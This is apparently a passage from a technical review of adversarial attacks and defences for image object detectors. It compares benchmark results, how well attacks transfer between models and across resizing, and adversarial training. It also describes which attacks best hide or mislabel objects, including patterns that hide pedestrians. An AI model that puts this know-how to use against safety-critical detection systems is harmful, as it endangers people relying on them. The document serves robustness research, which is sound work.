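| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps |
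|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| TOG, fabrication | 51.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 38.3 |
| EBAD | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| DPAttack | 46.8 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| DPatch | 55.3 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.7 |

TOG's untargeted attack is again the strongest by mAP, but the detectors keep more than 40% of their clean scores. In 2020, the vanishing attack left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.41 on COCO. Here it leaves 32.1, despite a larger budget and the same number of steps. Different weights are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

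The new implementation is a more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG from its published description, moving it from the TensorFlow framework to PyTorch, and they warn that their results may differ from the originals. The search also seems to stall. On Faster R-CNN, the first step of the vanishing attack removes 13.3 points and the next nine remove only 4.6 more. With the same budget and number of steps, Nazeri and colleagues reduced DETR's score from 42.0 to 7.0 using ordinary gradient steps. The higher scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence that detectors have become more robust.

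Giving every attack ten steps doesn't make the comparison fair either. The original DPatch takes between 1,000 and 200,000 steps, so ten steps is at most 1% of its normal run. Nguyen and colleagues justify the limit by saying that a defender would notice repeated queries. That is a good reason to limit a black-box attack, but an attacker with the weights can compute gradients on a private copy, so the defender sees only the finished image.

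Ranking by mAP also puts EBAD at a disadvantage, because EBAD tries to change the label of only one chosen object per image. On both detectors, EBAD lowers the mAP slightly less after ten steps than after one. Nguyen and colleagues observed that its average change to a pixel shrank from about 10 levels to about 5 as it ran. An attack that succeeds on its chosen object with a smaller change has improved, although its mAP result gets worse. Nguyen and colleagues left out success rates because the definition differs between attacks, but they could have applied one definition to all attacks with the same goal.

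Some of the published percentages are wrong too. For TOG's fabrication attack on Faster R-CNN, Nguyen and colleagues report a 14.77% drop in mAP, but a fall from 58.1 to 45.0 is a 22.5% drop. The published figure matches a fall from 52.8, YOLOv3's clean score, to 45.0. The mAP values are safer to use than the percentages.

### Vision-language detectors and small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also tested detectors that learn from text as well as images, including GLIP, which looks for objects named in a written prompt. With EBAD computed on each detector's own weights, GLIP lost 15% of its mAP, compared with 17% for Faster R-CNN, 18% for FCOS, 27% for RetinaNet and 43% for YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone. Only DETR lost less, at 8%.

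This is weak evidence that GLIP is robust. The test used only 500 images, and on the full set of 5,000, EBAD removed 22% of Faster R-CNN's mAP instead of 17%, a difference larger than the gap between Faster R-CNN and GLIP. EBAD is also a poor measure of the worst case, since even the weakened version of TOG removed 56% of Faster R-CNN's mAP. Nguyen and colleagues tested another vision-language detector, Grounding DINO, only with images computed on other models, so those results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who had its weights.

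Images altered using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 reduced other detectors' mAP most on small objects. A Faster R-CNN with a deeper backbone lost 27% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 14% on those larger than 96 by 96. One version of Grounding DINO lost 12% on small objects and 1.5% on large ones.

These losses are relative, and detectors usually start with lower scores on small objects. If a detector scored 20 on small objects and 50 on large ones, losses of 27% and 14% would be 5.4 and 7 points, so the small-object score would fall by a larger percentage but fewer points. For Grounding DINO, the relative losses are so far apart that the small-object score probably falls more in points too.

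### DetecBench

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests many more detectors with fewer kinds of attack. DetecBench, its object detection part, covers 61 detectors from MMDetection in 4,087 evaluations, nearly all on COCO. It uses three attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes the same steps as PGD but starts from the clean image.

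All three attacks are designed to raise the detector's loss in any way possible. The perturbation budget is 8 levels out of 255, and BIM and PGD take up to 20 steps of about 2.5 levels each. With these settings, BIM is almost the same as TOG's untargeted attack, which has nearly the same budget but half as many steps. DetecBench in effect extends the untargeted column of the 2020 table to dozens of newer detectors.

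The benchmark also applies image corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and fog, which involve no attacker. It summarizes each detector with two numbers, both based on the worst result:

$$\text{ReM} = \min(\text{mAP}_{\text{BIM}},\ \text{mAP}_{\text{PGD}}), \qquad \text{GAM} = \min_{c}\ \text{mAP}_c$$

ReM, the reliability measure, is the lower of a detector's scores under BIM and PGD after 20 attack steps. A detector that scores 6 under BIM and 5 under PGD has a ReM of 5. GAM, the generalization measure, is the detector's lowest score under any of 23 corruptions at medium severity.

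Detectors that do well on clean images also tend to do well on corrupted ones, but clean accuracy predicts ReM poorly. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* first describes the link between clean accuracy and ReM as weakly positive, then concludes that there is none. Under FGSM, however, most detectors' scores closely follow their clean scores. FGSM's single step may be too weak to reveal much more than clean accuracy does, so ranking detectors by their FGSM scores could largely repeat the ranking by clean accuracy.

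GLIP, DINO and RTMDet are among the detectors that combine high clean accuracy with relatively good scores under attack, but only with large backbones. Size alone helps only moderately. Transformer backbones have a slight edge under attack and a clearer one under corruption. The pairing of detector and backbone also matters. TOOD is among the more reliable detectors with a Swin transformer backbone and among the least reliable with a ConvNeXt one. The published analysis also lists MM Grounding DINO as reliable, but its place on the list is doubtful because, according to a later part of the analysis, testing this model under attack would have required too much computing power.

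DetecBench doesn't separate attacks by goal, so its scores can't show how a detector fails. In one of its examples, PGD makes a version of Deformable DETR report objects that aren't there, while blur and fog make the same detector miss most of the real ones. Both kinds of error lower the mAP, so a carmaker worried about missed pedestrians can't tell from ReM which of two detectors is safer.

Using only untargeted attacks can also make a detector look more robust than it is, as happened with AlignDETR under AFOG. BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point, so the lower of their two scores is a poor estimate of the worst case. DetecBench's attacks seem to level off after ten steps, but an attack with a different goal may still find a more damaging image within the same budget.

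*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* acknowledges that general-purpose attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. Its justification for using them is that they work on every architecture without adaptation and that the benchmark is meant to compare detectors. But TOG and AFOG show that attacks with separate goals, such as vanishing and fabrication, don't necessarily require much adaptation. Adding those two goals would roughly triple the computation needed for the iterative attacks, and this may be the greater obstacle.

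### When every score is close to zero

Under the most damaging goal for each, the five VOC detectors in the 2020 table all score near zero, between 0.14 and 0.57. YOLOv3's mislabelling scores moved by up to 1.4 points between April and July without any change to the formula, so the 0.43-point gap between the highest and lowest scores could easily disappear in another run. All five detectors fail at a budget of 8 levels, but the differences are too small to show which is most robust.

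Smaller budgets can reveal differences between detectors. Suppose two detectors both score 1 at a budget of 8 levels, but the first scores 60 and the second 20 at a budget of 1 level. The first withstands small changes much better, which a test at 8 levels alone would miss. A tester can run attacks at budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and report the one at which each detector loses half its clean mAP.

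The segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* offers some support for this approach. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, and L-infinity attacks of 8 levels made almost all of them fail completely, which left no pattern to analyse. Under less damaging L2 attacks, the models that scored better on clean images also tended to be more robust.

Once the scores have moved off the floor, a tester can also ask whether a detector is robust or merely accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest borrowing a measure called effective robustness from research on image classifiers:

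$$\rho(f) = P_{\text{adv}}(f) - \beta\left(P_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

$P_{\text{clean}}(f)$ and $P_{\text{adv}}(f)$ are the scores of detector $f$ before and after the attack, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many detectors that predicts the second score from the first. If detectors with a clean mAP of 50 typically score 20 under an attack and one scores 26, its effective robustness is 6. When the attack budget is large enough to reduce every detector's mAP to about 1, the curve is flat and effective robustness is close to zero for all of them.

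Success rates for each attack goal can distinguish detectors even at a budget where their mAPs are nearly the same. For example, two detectors could both have an mAP near 1 under the least likely mislabelling attack, while one gives the attacker's chosen label to 75% of its objects and the other to only 30%. The attacker would then have much less control over the second detector's labels, even though both detectors are about equally inaccurate.

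## Whether attacks carry over to other models, image sizes and software

A white-box score applies to one set of weights, running at one image size in one piece of software. An attacker who lacks the weights has to compute the altered images on a surrogate model. An attacker who has them may still not control what happens to the image before it reaches the detector, and the system may resize it, for example. Switching models or resizing the image can undo most of the damage TOG does.

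### Between the detectors of 2020

Chow and colleagues ran TOG's untargeted attack on each of their five PASCAL VOC detectors, then tested the other four on the resulting images. Each row of the table shows results for images computed on one detector, and each column gives the mAP of the detector tested on them.

| Computed on | YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
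|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.1 |
| SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

Sharing only a backbone or only a detection method was not enough for attacks to carry over strongly. Images made on Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of SSD300 only from 76.11 to 75.80, although both detectors use the VGG16 backbone. The two YOLOv3 models share a detection method but have different backbones, and images made on one lowered the other's mAP by 11% to 16%. The two versions of SSD share both the backbone and the method, and images made on one lowered the other's mAP by 24% in one direction and 51% in the other.

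Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate. TOG images made on SSD512 removed 47% of Faster R-CNN's mAP, while those made on Faster R-CNN removed 2% of SSD512's. A tester who used only Faster R-CNN as a surrogate would conclude that TOG hardly transfers.

Chow and colleagues also tested DAG, RAP and UEA images made on Faster R-CNN. DAG and RAP transferred about as poorly as TOG, and none of the three lowered any other detector's score by more than 4 points. UEA lowered scores by 29 to 40 points. Chow and colleagues attribute this to UEA's large distortion, since its biggest pixel change was 11 times TOG's. Wei and colleagues, who designed UEA, had credited its attack on the backbone's features. Running UEA within TOG's limit on pixel changes would help decide between the two explanations.

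### Resizing

Faster R-CNN accepts images of different sizes, so Chow and colleagues could separate the effect of resizing from that of changing the model. They attacked the network at one image size and tested the same network at others. The table gives its mAP.

| Attack (size attacked) | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
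| TOG (600) | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| DAG (600) | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
| RAP (600) | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| UEA (300) | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.61 | 18.07 | 16.32 | 17.34 |

RAP loses most of its effect when the attacked images are resized. TOG stays effective when they are enlarged but loses much of its effect when they are shrunk. YOLOv3 shows the same pattern. The Darknet53 version's mAP on images attacked at 416 by 416 pixels was 0.56 at that size, 12.16 at 480 and 25.26 at 352.

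Shrinking an image weakens an attack more than enlarging it does, because shrinking discards pixels. Chow and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies existing pixels without blending them. Halving an image's width and height this way keeps one pixel in four, while enlarging it only repeats some pixels. They chose this method because they found it preserved the attack's pattern better than others. If an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one of these changes in full, while averaging the four pixels cancels them out. A system that blends pixels when it shrinks an image may therefore weaken TOG more than the table shows.

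These results also help to interpret the transfer table, because the five detectors use different input sizes. Attack images made on Faster R-CNN had to be shrunk from 600 to 300 pixels a side for SSD300, and at that size Faster R-CNN keeps 77% of its own mAP. Shrinking the images probably removed much of the attack's effect before they reached SSD300. Resizing can't explain the result for SSD512, because at 500 pixels the images still reduce Faster R-CNN's mAP to 15.07, while SSD512, at almost the same size, still has an mAP of 78.09.

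### A different failure on the new model

An attack can also transfer to another model without having the effect it was designed for. Chow and colleagues used SSD300 to run TOG's targeted attacks on a photograph of a person on a bicycle, then tested the altered images on three other detectors. On SSD512, the vanishing attack still hid both the person and the bicycle, and the fabrication attack still produced many false objects, though fewer than on SSD300. The mislabeling attack that aimed for the least likely class made SSD512 report extra objects instead of mislabeling the real ones, and the one that aimed for the most likely class had no effect.

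This single photograph shows only that the type of failure can change. The transfer table can't show how often that happens because it covers only the untargeted attack. A tester who wants to know whether an outsider could hide pedestrians has to count the pedestrians the target detector misses, because a lower mAP could come from false boxes even if the images came from a vanishing attack.

### TOG across YOLO versions

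Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, tested transfer within one family of detectors on a much larger scale. They trained a large and a small version each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on each of three collections of ship photographs and on every combination of them, which gave 42 detectors with a single class, "maritime object". They used each detector to attack all 42, including itself, with TOG's fabrication attack at its usual strength of 8 levels and ten steps.

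The 1,764 attacks reduced mAP only slightly on average, by 8.6% when the small YOLOv3 was the surrogate and by about 10.9% with the larger YOLOv5 or YOLOv8. These averages slightly overstate transfer because they include the white-box attacks, which are 7 of the 294 for each surrogate design. If each of those removed 90% of the mAP, they would add about 2 points to the average. However, the loss of mAP may understate how many phantom ships the attack created.

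Attacks may carry over better when the surrogate is trained on the same public data as the target. Manasut and colleagues found that surrogates trained on all three collections did better than those trained on one, which they link to overlap with the target's training data. The averages for surrogates trained on a single collection are more mixed.

| Surrogate's training data | Loss of mAP, all targets | Loss of mAP, targets with no shared training data |
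|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.45% | 2.23% |
| SeaShips | 5.70% | 6.39% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.07% | 7.37% |

Whether the surrogate and target share data seems to matter a great deal for ABOships-PLUS and not at all for SeaShips, but the choice of targets may explain this difference. ABOships-PLUS has many small boats that blend into the background, and detectors trained and tested on it degraded the most under attack. Excluding targets that share data with an ABOships-PLUS surrogate removes all of these detectors, while doing the same for a SeaShips surrogate leaves some of them in. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of shared data with the effect of targets that are easier to attack. Comparing different surrogates on the same target and images would separate the two.

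### Attacks designed to transfer

TOG follows the gradient of one detector's loss, and its update rule has no term that favours changes that would also affect other detectors. Running it for longer may not improve transfer. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) found that images made on Faster R-CNN transferred best after about 20 steps, and that further steps overfitted them to that model. A tester may therefore need a long run for the white-box score and a shorter one for transfer.

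CAA, EBAD and OSFD are each designed to make transfer more likely. CAA exploits the way a detector's output for one object often depends on the other objects in the scene. Cai and colleagues use statistics on which classes appear together, and on their usual relative positions and sizes, to plan a consistent set of false labels. For instance, to get a car labelled as a boat, the attack might also get a nearby object labelled as a boat, so that the surroundings support the false label on any detector that uses context.

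EBAD attacks several surrogates at once, on the assumption that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unfamiliar detector. Adding up the surrogates' losses doesn't work well, because each design computes its loss differently. Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so the combined gradient came almost entirely from YOLOv3. They correct this by giving surrogate $i$ the weight

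$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is its loss and $N$ is the number of surrogates. With two surrogates whose losses are 60 and 1, the weights are 0.51 and 30.5, and each contributes 30.5 to the total at the start.

EBAD then adapts the weights to the target. It sends the altered image to the target detector, and if the attack fails, it raises or lowers one weight, computes a new image and tries again. It keeps whichever weight gives the lowest loss on the target. The table shows how often the chosen object received the chosen label on two detectors that were not among the surrogates. The test used PASCAL VOC images, a stated limit of 30 levels and at most five queries.

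| Attack | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| surrogates with equal weights | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| balanced weights | 48.8% | 29.2% |
| equal weights, then adjusted by queries | 47.2% | 33.4% |
| balanced weights, then adjusted by queries | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| CAA | 42.0% | 40.2% |

Balancing and queries each help, and adding queries to balancing doubles the success rate on DETR. But the queries need the target's loss value, which a commercial service is unlikely to reveal, so Winter and colleagues class EBAD as a grey-box attack.

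OSFD, by Ding and colleagues, attacks the backbone, as UEA did. It weakens the features that correspond to objects and strengthens those around the objects' edges, so that other detectors confuse objects with background. It also varies the image during the attack so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact input. OSFD does not aim for a particular kind of failure.

### A benchmark built around transfer

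Winter and colleagues compared these three attacks and Phantom Sponges, the universal pattern that floods NMS with boxes, in a benchmark published in February 2026. It has seven detectors, all from the MMDetection library. All of them trained on COCO, and the test images come from PASCAL VOC 2007, whose 20 classes are also in COCO. The attacks had different access to the detectors:

- CAA used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates.
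- EBAD sent its queries to one of its own surrogates, either YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN.
- OSFD ran separately on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a version of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines objects, with a Swin transformer backbone.
- Phantom Sponges trained its pattern on YOLOv3 with a separate set of images.

The benchmark uses FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO only as targets. Against them, it tests a weaker form of EBAD than Cai and colleagues designed, because the attack never adjusts its weights to the detector under test.

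Winter and colleagues left out TOG after finding that its adversarial images hardly carried over between two versions of YOLOv3, the one in TOG's own code and the one in MMDetection. The table gives the mAP of each version.

| Attack | YOLOv3, TOG's code | YOLOv3, MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
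| mislabelling, most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because two versions of a detector can differ in their weights, training images and resizing as well as their code. The mAP scores on TOG's own version are also surprisingly high, at 17.22 for vanishing and 37.09 for fabrication. In 2020, each of these attacks left YOLOv3 with an mAP below 0.5 on PASCAL VOC. Some difference in the set-up probably weakened both attacks even before they were transferred.

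TOG sometimes transfers well. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ran TOG's vanishing attack on Faster R-CNN and tested the resulting images on four other detectors from MMDetection. The mAP fell from 54.0 to 20.0 for ATSS, from 54.0 to 27.5 for FCOS, from 59.0 to 42.7 for GFL and from 61.0 to 41.4 for DetectoRS. Detectors from one library often start from the same pretrained backbone weights and prepare images in the same way, which may explain why TOG transferred so much better here than in 2020. Most of the evidence that TOG transfers badly therefore comes from unfavourable pairs of models.

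Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of the benchmark because it resizes each image before attacking it, and they wanted altered images of the original size. With changes of up to 30 levels, AFOG reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 on clean images to 13.23 at the size it had attacked. When they resized the altered images back to their original size, the score rose to 66.56. This is a serious weakness for an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, but it may come more from altering the resized image than from AFOG's loss. An attack can instead alter the original image and include the resizing in its gradient calculation, so that it looks for changes that survive it, but Winter and colleagues' result doesn't show how AFOG would perform that way.

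The benchmark has no vanishing attacks, which make a detector miss objects. Winter and colleagues say that no recent one has available code, but their own survey lists TOG's code as public, and both TOG and AFOG have a vanishing mode. Choosing attacks for their ability to transfer left the benchmark without a test of the failure that matters most when a car has to detect a pedestrian.

### Do transformers resist transferred attacks?

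The next table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. An asterisk marks cases where the attack had access to the tested detector's weights. CAA and EBAD are at a stated strength of 30, and the EBAD figures are for the version that queried YOLOv3.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
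|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
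| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transfers far better than the other attacks. Images made on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of every detector except DINO by more than 84%, and FCOS lost slightly more than YOLOv3 itself. OSFD limits pixel changes to far less than UEA's largest change, so distorting the backbone's features can apparently produce strong transfer without such large changes. This supports Wei and colleagues' explanation of UEA, although UEA's large pixel changes may also have helped.

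Phantom Sponges did the least damage in the benchmark. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attack using one pattern for all images and trying to preserve the real detections. Yet in the original experiments, a pattern with the same budget and the same weight on the number of boxes hid most objects from a small YOLOv5. The mild effect may therefore depend on the detector or the images as much as on the aim of the attack.

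Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors, but the table supports this only for DINO. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of DETR, also a transformer detector, by 89.5%. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5% of its mAP, slightly more than the entirely convolutional YOLOX. Under CAA and EBAD, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN were both hard to attack, but DETR was not. Whether a detector is convolutional or uses a transformer therefore doesn't predict whether it resists these attacks.

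Similarity between the target and the surrogate explains some of the pattern. DINO lost 15.4% of its mAP to OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN and 27.3% to those made on YOLOv3. It lost 40.2%, falling from 89.6 to about 54, when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone than DINO's. DETR has the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN. Li, Xu and colleagues' attack, LGP, pushes the best boxes for each object towards the background. LGP images made on Faster R-CNN also lowered the mAP of Deformable DETR, another transformer detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 60.7 to 25.8. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method* also reports that images made on ResNet-based detectors worked against most other detectors.

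DINO is the only one of the seven detectors that uses transformers, but it also has the largest backbone and the highest clean mAP. The three detectors with the highest clean mAP also lost the least to CAA and EBAD. To find out which of these differences matters, a tester could run DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and Mask R-CNN with DINO's Swin-L backbone on the same images. If Mask R-CNN gained resistance and DINO lost it, the transformer detection method would not be the cause.

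DINO's resistance also disappears when the attacker has its weights, as the white-box tests of AFOG showed. A good score in a transfer test shows only that attack images made using particular surrogates don't fool the detector, which is a much weaker property than robustness.

For FCOS and Mask R-CNN, the mAP results above are more reliable than a separate table that measures how attacks affect localization and classification. That table has identical rows for the two detectors, including their scores on clean images. The duplicated row probably belongs to FCOS, because every other detector scores higher on localization alone than on mAP. The row's clean localization score is 81.6, which is above FCOS's clean mAP of 78.9 but below Mask R-CNN's 86.9.

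### Patches that transfer in one direction

A transformer can also be the better surrogate. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, and tested how well patterns made for one detector worked on others. Patterns made for Deformable DETR, a transformer, succeeded in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases on three YOLO models. Patterns made for those YOLO models succeeded in 16.19% to 61.90% of cases on Deformable DETR, depending on the YOLO model. Within the YOLO family, a pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2.

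Attacks transferred least well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 3.81% to 29.90%. In another comparison in the same paper, however, a pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded in 79.24% of cases on Faster R-CNN. These results are hard to reconcile, so the lower rates are weak evidence about two-stage detectors.

Huang and colleagues also tried their YOLOv2 pattern on small versions of three newer YOLO models. YOLOv8 still detected 64% of the pedestrians and YOLOv10 detected 67%, while YOLOv12, which has attention in its backbone, detected 92%. YOLOv12 would look safe if YOLOv2 were the only surrogate, but the results for Deformable DETR suggest that the test is worth repeating with a surrogate that also uses attention.

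## Testing defences with a fixed set of attacks

Developers of a defence usually train or modify a detector, run a few known attacks on it, and report the remaining mAP. How well this result predicts the detector's performance under other attacks depends on which attacks were chosen and whether any was designed with the defence in mind.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked images with their correct boxes and labels. Zhang and Wang were among the first to adapt it from classifiers to detectors. For each training image, their method does the following:

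1. It starts from a random point within a budget of 8 levels.
2. It takes one gradient step that raises the class loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss.
3. It keeps whichever of the two altered images has the higher total loss.
4. It updates the detector's weights using that image.

The method treats the two losses separately because their gradients partly conflict. When Zhang and Wang trained SSD on images altered to raise the total loss, its mAP under an attack on the class loss was 18.3, compared with 29.1 for the four-step method.

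*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) addresses another imbalance, between object classes. In a photograph of ten people and one dog, the people dominate the loss, so an attack that maximises the total loss may not affect how the detector handles the dog. The method balances the loss across classes and caps each part so that none can outweigh the rest.

RobustDet, the detector presented in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, uses different convolution filters for images that look clean and images that look attacked. A small network called the discriminator takes in the image and outputs weights, which the detector uses to mix several versions of each filter. A second version of RobustDet also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features. The table gives the mAP of SSD with each defence on PASCAL VOC. The CWA attack spreads its damage evenly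 over the classes.

| Defence | Clean | PGD on class loss | PGD on box loss | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Zhang and Wang | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| class-aware training | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 50.3 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |

RobustDet seems to avoid most of the accuracy loss on clean images that adversarial training causes, but the comparison isn't controlled. Zhang and Wang trained their SSD from scratch with batch normalization, a step that rescales the features inside the network, whereas RobustDet started from a trained SSD without it. Lébé and colleagues later repeated Zhang and Wang's method with an L2 budget. Their faithful copy scored 46.6 on clean images, while a version with a different optimizer and no batch normalization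 scored 64.1 and did better under all six test attacks. Much of the 27-point gap in the table may therefore come from the training set-up.

The two PGD columns are also the least informative about RobustDet, because it trained on PGD attacks with the same budget.

A simpler approach changes only the starting weights. Detectors normally start from a backbone trained on clean images. According to Winter and colleagues, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2025) reports that starting from a backbone trained on attacked images made detectors much more robust without any change to their design. An experiment by Lébé and colleagues fits this finding. When they adjusted only the class loss during training, the detector's resistance to attacks on the box loss also changed, which suggests that the shared features had changed.

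### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues tested which attacks produce the best training images. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 for 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC images altered by different attacks. The table gives the detector's mAP on test images. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are the attacks' stated strengths, and the OSFD images were made using YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
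|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

A detector trained only on OSFD images has an mAP of 53.5 against EBAD at strength 50. Replacing a quarter of those images with EBAD images raises this to 64.8 and lowers mAP on clean images by only half a point. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacks' different effects, since OSFD disrupts detection in general while EBAD changes labels. Mixing clean images into the training set worked badly. When only a quarter of the images were attacked, the CAA-trained detector's mAP against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0,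 while its mAP on clean images rose by about 2 points.

The test attacks largely match the training attacks. The training mixture did not include CAA or Phantom Sponges, two of the four attacks in the table. However, CAA changes labels, as EBAD does, and Phantom Sponges hardly harms even the undefended detector. The gain from 53.5 to 64.8 comes from adding the test attack to the training set. The table has no results for the mixture against a very different kind of attack, such as TOG's vanishing attack.

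The scores also suggest that Winter and colleagues computed the attacked test images on the original YOLOv3 and reused them for each defended version. The detector trained on EBAD at strength 50 scores 68.7 on clean images but 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at strength 10. An attack computed on that detector should not improve its score. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised the mAP under the same weak attack from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues credit the better match between training and test images, but the attack may have weakened because it was computed on the weights before fine-tuning. OSFD, which transfers well, lost almost none of its effect. If this reading is right, the table measures resistance to transferred attacks, and an attacker with the defended weights could do much more damage.

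### Why a suite overstates robustness

Even a well-run test can only put an upper limit on robustness. Let $s(x)$ be any score for the detector's output on image $x$, such as the share of real objects it finds, and let $\delta_a$ be the change that attack $a$ makes. For a suite $A$ whose attacks all stay within the allowed set of changes $S$,

$$\min_{\delta \in S} s(x+\delta)\ \le\ \min_{a \in A} s(x+\delta_a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(x+\delta_a)$$

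The suite tries only a few of the enormous number of possible changes, so its lowest score can equal the detector's true worst-case score but never fall below it. Adding an attack either lowers this upper limit on the worst-case score or leaves it unchanged.

A defence tested against a fixed set of attacks can turn out to be weaker against a later one, as happened with adversarial training. When Zhang and Wang ran white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels on their defended SSD with a VGG16 backbone, the lowest mAP on PASCAL VOC was 28.5, under DAG. CWA, which appeared two years later, reduced the same defence's mAP to 18.2.

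The strongest attack on an undefended detector may not be the strongest on a defended one. With an L2 budget of 3, DAG damaged Lébé and colleagues' ordinary SSD more than PGD on the class loss did. The order was reversed on LipSSD, which scored 25.7 under DAG and 16.6 under PGD. A tester who chose DAG because of its results on SSD would have overestimated LipSSD's robustness by about 9 points.

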